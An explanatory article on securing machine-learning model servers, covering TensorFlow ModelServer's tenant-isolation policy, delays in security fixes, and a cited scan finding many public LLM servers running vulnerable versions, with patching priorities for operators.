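TensorFlow's ModelServer can load several customers' models and run them in parallel. TensorFlow's policy makes isolating the customers from each other "the responsibility of the users to design and implement". If an operator doesn't isolate them, the project doesn't treat the result as a vulnerability in TensorFlow.

The policy recommends separating customers' data and network connections, since a malicious customer could otherwise send a model to run under somebody else's identity. It suggests limits on requests and monitors that restart a broken server to deal with models that exhaust the server's resources. It also says there is no good way to detect a malicious model, so customers who share models with each other should run them in a sandbox.

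This is a fair division of work, because TensorFlow's developers can't know who an operator's customers are. But it leaves an operator who loads two customers' models into ModelServer with no isolation between them by default. The simplest remedy is to run one server process per customer, each in its own sandbox. This uses more memory, since every process loads its own copy of TensorFlow, and customers share a GPU less efficiently.

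### How long fixes take to arrive

A fix doesn't protect users until they install it, and the first delay is in the project itself. TensorFlow generally holds security fixes for its quarterly releases, so a fix may wait up to three months. OSS-Fuzz publishes unresolved reports after 90 days. If developers don't deal with a report promptly, its details can become public before users have a fixed version to install.

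Users then add further delays. Teams often stay on one version of PyTorch or TensorFlow because an upgrade can change a model's results or require a different GPU driver. Some programs, such as the Android apps that copied llama.cpp's old sample code, contain a private copy of a library, and each copy needs its own update.

*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* measured how many public servers were running vulnerable versions of 21 projects, including Ollama and the chat interface Open WebUI. The researchers looked for the servers with an internet search engine. Of the 63,243 that responded, 28,870 (45.6%) had at least one known flaw that an attacker could trigger remotely. The share was 83.9% for RAGFlow, a smaller project that searches documents.

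These figures show how many servers were exposed at one time, not how long each had gone without a fix. The researchers judged most servers by their reported version number, so a server patched by hand would count as vulnerable. Probably few of the flaws were memory errors, since the largest group among the 529 CVEs was path traversal, in which a request reaches files outside the intended folder. The scan also couldn't detect PyTorch or TensorFlow inside other applications. Even so, if almost half of the operators in the scan had left a remotely exploitable flaw unpatched, there is little reason to expect operators to fix a faulty kernel deep inside a library any faster.

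An operator with limited time should first update the sandbox software, GPU driver and operating-system kernel, along with any service that reads files or tensors from untrusted code. The copy of PyTorch inside the sandbox can wait if the code there can already run arbitrary programs. If no fix exists, the operator can turn off the affected feature or take the service off the public internet.
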